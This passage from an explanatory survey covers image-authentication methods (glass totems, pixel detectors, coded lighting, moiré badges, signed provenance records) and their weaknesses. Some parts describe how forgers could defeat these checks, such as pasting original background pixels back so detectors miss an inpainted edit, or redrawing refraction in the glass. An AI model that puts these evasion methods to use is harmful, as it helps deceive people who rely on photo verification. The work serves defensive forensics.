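The defence assumes that Eve doesn't know the totems' properties, but the experiments do not test this assumption. The balls came from a shop, and their size and refractive index came from the manufacturer's specifications, which a forger could also look up. None of the test forgeries were made by someone who used the correct index, or even a good guess, to redraw the glass. A forger with identical balls could also photograph a lookalike in a staged scene, and the check would find no inconsistency because the geometry would be genuine.

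A custom-made totem would be harder to copy, but every picture of it gives a forger some information about it. *DiffTrans* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recovers the shape and refractive index of a transparent object from many views of it. On six synthetic objects, four of its estimates of the index were within 0.025 of the true value, and the other two were about 0.09 too high. For the 30-degree ray, an estimate of 1.471 instead of the true 1.485 would put the forger about 2 cm off at 3 metres, and an estimate of 1.54 instead of 1.45 would put them about 13 cm off. The method needs images from all round the object, which a forger with a single photograph doesn't have, but a politician who used the same totems at every speech would gradually supply them.

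*A New Framework for Refraction-Based Image Verification* (Simhon, 2024), which Isola supervised, extends the method beyond spheres. It proposes scanning a laser over a scene and training a network on the distortion the glass produces. The trained network acts as the key, so the totem can have any shape, including one whose effect on light can't be written as a formula. In simulation, with enough laser samples, the system located added content, removed content and changed textures, and it ran faster than the earlier method. Simhon did not demonstrate it with real glass. In real use, the verifier would have to work out an irregular object's orientation as well as its position, which isn't necessary with a ball because it looks the same whichever way it is turned.

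### Whether generators can draw the glass

Up to late 2025, standard image generators were poor at rendering glass, so a forger who relied on one would probably get the glass wrong. In *Refracting Reality*, Yin, Tao and Campbell (2025) used five image models to generate scenes containing a transparent object. A solid glass ball should show the background upside down and reversed left to right, with more distortion towards the edge. The models usually produced something else. In one generated living room, the sofa behind the ball was missing from the glass.

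*OmniPhys* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 image models on 1,551 prompts about everyday physics, about a quarter of them on optics. An image counted only if it passed every question in an automated check. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 33.7% of the time overall, and even the strongest commercial models scored near zero on reflection. The automated check matched the majority of human raters on 80% of sampled images, so these figures are rough. A forger would need four balls in a photograph to be consistent with one another, and none of the prompts was designed to test that. The newest models in these two studies date from around the end of 2025, and later ones may do better.

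However, a forger can make more realistic glass without a generator that has learned optics. Yin and colleagues' method, Snellcaster, estimates the depth of each part of a picture and traces rays through a virtual glass object. At each step of generation, it makes the pixels in the glass match whatever the rays hit. It also generates a panorama to fill in parts of the scene that the picture doesn't show. Across 300 combinations of scene and object, its LPIPS distance from a physically rendered reference was 0.24, compared with 0.47 to 0.53 for the ordinary models (lower is better). The method also put plausible glass balls into real photographs of a kitchen and a park at night.

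A forger could use Snellcaster against totems by removing a person from the photograph and then redrawing each ball to match the altered room. Snellcaster handles one object at a time, needs the object's shape and refractive index, and estimates depth from a single picture. If the balls were shop-bought, the forger would already know their shape and index, and would mainly need to get the room's 3D layout right. Snellcaster's typical brightness error inside the glass was about 15% of the full range, although part of that comes from incorrect lighting in the reference. No published experiment seems to have tested such a forgery against the totem check.

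## Choosing a check for a picture in doubt

The right check for a doubtful picture depends mostly on what someone could control before anyone doubted it. A person who comes across a picture online had no control over it, so they can check only its pixels and context.

### A generated picture found online

Detectors that examine pixels, like the patch detectors of 2020, are the obvious tool for checking a picture in doubt. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues tested how well such detectors work on pictures that have circulated publicly. They searched news sites, fact-checks and social media posts, and kept 600 images with evidence, such as the creator's admission or a published investigation, that AI had generated or edited them. They added 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. They left screenshots and compressed copies as they were.

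Ten detectors that judge the image alone had balanced accuracies between 50.5% and 66.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The best, B-Free, caught 36% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3% of the photographs. All ten were also worse at ranking fakes above real images than they had been on older benchmarks, so changing the cut-off would not restore their earlier performance.

Compression and screenshots probably explain only part of the drop. One of the older benchmarks contains pictures that its makers sent through social platforms, captured from a screen or photographed again. PE-518, a detector that Yu and colleagues trained, had a balanced accuracy of 90.7% on that benchmark and 60.6% on the circulating pictures. The new collection also includes small edits to real photographs, and its fakes look more like press pictures than the digital art in some older collections does.

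General-purpose AI models that accept both images and text did better, averaging 73.1%. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash came first, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. These models can use knowledge of events as well as visual flaws. Kimi-K3, for example, classified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models may have been trained on the pictures, which would make their scores too high.

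It makes sense to give an image-only detector the cropped picture and a general-purpose model the whole post. When Yu and colleagues cropped posts down to the picture, the image-only detectors caught 5 percentage points more of the fakes on average, while the general-purpose models caught 12.8 points fewer. For example, GPT-5.6-sol rejected a train picture with a visible watermark from the video generator Sora, but accepted it once the crop had removed the watermark.

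Even a much better detector raises mostly false alarms if few of the pictures it examines are fake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. If a platform runs it on 10,000 pictures, 1% of them fake, it flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real pictures, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are right. If a fact-checker runs it on suspicious pictures, half of them fake, 95% of its alarms are right. At the error rates from the October test, about 28% of Gemini-3.8-Flash's alarms on the platform would be right. It catches far fewer fakes than the example detector, but it wrongly flags only about a third as many real pictures.

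People have the same trouble with false alarms. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum whose members judge together whether pictures and videos are real. On 285 posts where the submitter had supplied the answer, the group was right 72.3% of the time. It missed 24 of the 119 AI items but called 55 of the 166 real ones fake, and these false alarms became more common over the year. Submitters chose the posts as challenges, so the figures may not apply to everyday pictures. Only about 4% of the comments that gave reasons traced an item to its source, although Elmas regards this as some of the strongest evidence available. For someone checking a single picture, finding where it first appeared is probably more useful than another detector score.

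Better training may still improve the detectors. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) adjust a generator until its pictures fool a detector, then retrain the detector on those pictures. The first round raised the average balanced accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet across seven benchmarks by 14.6%, and two further rounds added 1.3% and 0.7%. Chai and colleagues ran a closely similar experiment when they trained a generator to evade their detector, but they stopped after one round. Cao and colleagues do not mention that experiment in their review of earlier work, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. Yu and colleagues do not cite the 2020 patch study either.

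### A photograph with one part regenerated

Inpainting software replaces a chosen part of a photograph with generated content. A patch detector should suit this case, since a map of its scores could in principle show which part is false. But Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that most detectors recognise such pictures by a trace that is largely unrelated to the false part.

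The trace comes from the way most current inpainting tools work. They compress the entire photograph with a network called an autoencoder, generate the new content in compressed form, and then rebuild the entire picture. The rebuilt background looks almost the same as before but has lost some of its finest detail, including the camera's noise. To see how much detectors depended on this loss, Nebioglu and colleagues copied the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region:

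$$x_{\text{exchanged}} = M \odot x_{\text{inpainted}} + (1 - M) \odot x_{\text{original}}$$

*M* is 1 for pixels in the edited region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. This step, called Inpainting Exchange, leaves the false content unchanged. The researchers made 30,000 matched sets, each with a real photograph, an inpainted version and an exchanged version. On samples of 1,000 images, the accuracy of two commercial services fell to about 55%, from 91.4% for Hive Moderation and 92.6% for Sightengine. Hive caught 83% of the ordinary inpainted pictures but only 10% of the exchanged ones.

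They then varied the edited region and the background separately. The last column shows how often Corvi2023, a detector that relies on the balance of fine and coarse detail, labeled each kind of picture as fake.

| Picture | Edited region | Background | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | original | original | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | rebuilt | rebuilt | 91% |
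| Inpainted picture with the real content put back | original | rebuilt | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainting | generated | rebuilt | 89% |
| Inpainting Exchange | generated | original | 11% |

Replacing all the false content with real content lowered the rate by one point, while restoring the background lowered it by 78 points. The second row also matters to anyone accused of faking a picture, because software that only passes a real photograph through an autoencoder can make it look generated.

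Forgers can benefit from this without knowing about it, because several common tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, can already keep the original background. B-Free, a detector built to avoid such shortcuts, has the same problem. It scored 81.1% on exchanged pictures overall, but 56% on those where the edit covered a fifth of the picture or less, which made up about three quarters of the set.

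Nebioglu and colleagues did not test the truncated classifiers or cite the 2020 study, but their results make it less likely that patch maps can locate this kind of edit. On an ordinary inpainted picture, a map might highlight the whole picture, because the entire background contains the trace. Corvi2023 was as accurate on the background alone as on the full picture. In an exchanged picture, only the false patches differ from a photograph, and averaging over the picture weakens their effect.

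Those patches still contain evidence. When Nebioglu and colleagues showed one detector only the edited region of exchanged pictures, its accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 56.3% on the full pictures, so it could often recognise the false content when limited to the right region. Training on exchanged pictures helped less than this might suggest. The best of four networks reached 75.3%, and training on a mixture of ordinary and exchanged pictures gave only 58.6% on an unfamiliar inpainting tool. Nebioglu and colleagues think the next step may be to label the false patches during training. Chai and colleagues had labelled every patch of a fake as fake, which is right for a fully generated face but mislabels the untouched parts of an edited photograph.

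Until detectors can find the altered part, the best check is to find the original photograph. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited pictures, and tested whether each of 24 systems would flag the edit and accept the original. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both. One of the edits removed two parked vehicles from a photograph that somebody then submitted as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems told the two versions apart, but anyone can see the difference when the two are side by side.

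### A speaker filmed by strangers

A public speaker can arrange the room but can't choose the audience's cameras. Ma and colleagues designed glass totems for this situation, and more recent methods mostly use light instead. The idea of using light predates totems. In 2003, *Improvements to time bracketed authentication* proposed lamps whose brightness, colour or position would follow the sound in the room, so that anyone who changed the recorded words would also have to change the lighting.

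Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, make each lamp flicker slightly according to a secret random code. The brightness of one pixel over time is then

$$y(t) = (l + c(t))\,r + n(t)$$

where *l* is the lamp's average brightness, *c(t)* is the code, *r* is the share of the lamp's light that reaches the camera from that point, and *n(t)* is noise. The code averages zero, so an analyst who knows it can estimate *r* by multiplying each frame's brightness by the code, adding up the results and dividing by the sum of the squared code values.

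In a made-up example, the code is +1, −1, +1, −1 and a pixel on the wall has the values 102, 98, 102, 98. The estimate is (102 − 98 + 102 − 98) / 4, or 2. A pixel in an object that a forger pasted in stays at 100, so its estimate is 0. Repeating this for every pixel gives a picture of the room as if only that lamp were on, with the pasted object in black.

The code also shows when each frame was filmed. Michael and colleagues filmed a mock interview and replaced some answers with footage from an earlier sound check. When they matched the flicker against the code, they found that the inserted footage was filmed before the questions. They tested nine real scenes, including a public event where more than 100 people failed to notice the flicker. One of their light sources was a modified lamp that costs less than $50. Their results are mostly pictures for an analyst to interpret, so they give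 little indication of how many edits would go unnoticed.

Sunlight, fast movement and dark surfaces all weaken the signal from coded lamps. Recolouring an object without changing its shape is especially hard to detect, both with coded lamps and with totems. Even a forger who learns the code has to work out how the false content would look under each lamp, much as a forger of a totem photograph has to redraw what appears in the glass.

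This is the clearest case of later work taking account of the totem study. Michael and colleagues cite it as an earlier way of changing a scene to expose edits, but object that the balls must stay in view and take up much of the picture. Their own technique has other roots, and they name a 1998 method for watermarking video and a coding scheme from wireless networks as close relatives.

VeriLight, described in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures*, has the same aim, but that paper's review of earlier methods does not mention totems. Its device films the speaker and, every 4.5 seconds, reduces the speaker's identity and facial movements to a few hundred bits. It adds a code computed with a secret key and projects the result faintly onto a nearby wall or podium. A verification service reads the projected data from an audience member's video and compares it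 with the face in that video. A forger could copy the flicker of a noise-coded lamp from a real video onto a fake one, but VeriLight's signal describes what the speaker was doing at that moment, so a copy would not match the fake video.

The Columbia researchers recorded 20 people with four cameras and made 2,356 deepfakes from the videos. VeriLight identified every fake, although it could not find the signal in 36 videos, six of them genuine, all from one participant's session. The test conditions were favourable, since the camera must stay still and, without zoom, be within about 3 metres, which excludes most of the audience at a large speech. The signal covers only the face, so VeriLight would not detect changes to the speaker's clothes or the background. Short edits are also harder to catch. When a change took up only 10 to 20% of a 4.5-second window, VeriLight rated the fake as more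 suspicious than a real recording 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes a third kind of coded light. It switches LEDs between two colour mixtures that look like the same white to people but not to a camera. It can reveal that somebody filmed a scene somewhere other than the claimed location.

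The closest relative of totems in physical form is a badge. Qing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Moiré Video Authentication*, put a ribbed plastic sheet over a pattern of fine printed stripes, which together produce broad bands that slide as the badge moves relative to the camera. In a real video, the bands' shift in phase Δφ is proportional to the badge's sideways movement in the picture Δu, once the software has removed the effect of the camera turning:

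$$\Delta\varphi = \pm\frac{2\pi g}{p\,f}\,\Delta u$$

*g* is the gap between the two layers, *p* is the spacing of the printed stripes and *f* is the camera's focal length. All three stay fixed during a recording, so a verifier only has to check that the two movements rise and fall together. Unlike totems, the badge needs no secret and no camera calibration. Qing and colleagues made 87 real recordings of 12 people and found that the movements matched much better in the real recordings than in AI-generated videos. But the badge protects much less of the scene than totems do. The test uses only the badge's pixels, so it can't detect that someone has replaced the speaker's face and left the badge alone.

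All these newer methods depend on changes over time, so they need video. Of the methods discussed, only totems apply to a single still photograph of a speaker.

### A newsroom with its own camera

A photographer who controls the camera can use the remedy that Isola mentioned in 2019, a cryptographic signature. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. In outline, a record works like this:

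1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel does.
2. It puts the hash in a record with other statements, such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key.
3. If an editor crops the picture, the editing software computes a new hash, writes a new record that mentions the crop and refers back to the first one, and signs that too.
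4. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures with public keys. If someone has altered the picture without signing it again, the hashes do not match.

The photographer can also send the hash to a timestamping service. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024) explains that anyone can then confirm that the picture existed by a certain date without trusting the person who supplies it, and that the service doesn't need to see the picture. An early date can settle a dispute between two versions, since the altered one can't be older than the original.

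A valid record proves that the holder of a key vouched for certain statements about one exact file. The scene may still not be genuine, because a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

Records are also easy to lose. Even ordinary compression breaks the match between a picture and its record unless the compression software signs the new version. Elmas notes that social media platforms can strip the record. A picture without a record may therefore be authentic. A newsroom should keep the original signed file to show to anyone who questions a copy.

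Someone can forge a signed picture without breaking the cryptography. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued for the Z6III camera, after a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken.

*NOWA* (2025) describes a method that doesn't rely on a separate record, which others could remove. A specially made mask in the camera's light path leaves a hidden pattern in every image, and damage to the pattern shows where someone has edited the image. Like signing, this helps only photographers who have the right camera.

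Watermarks such as Google's SynthID help only when the generator's maker adds them. Elmas cites tests in which attackers who knew a marking system's inner workings removed or forged its marks more than 80% of the time. China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated images since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark such images in a form that software can read. Companies that obey these laws will make many fakes easier to identify, but a forger can download a model and run it without adding any mark.
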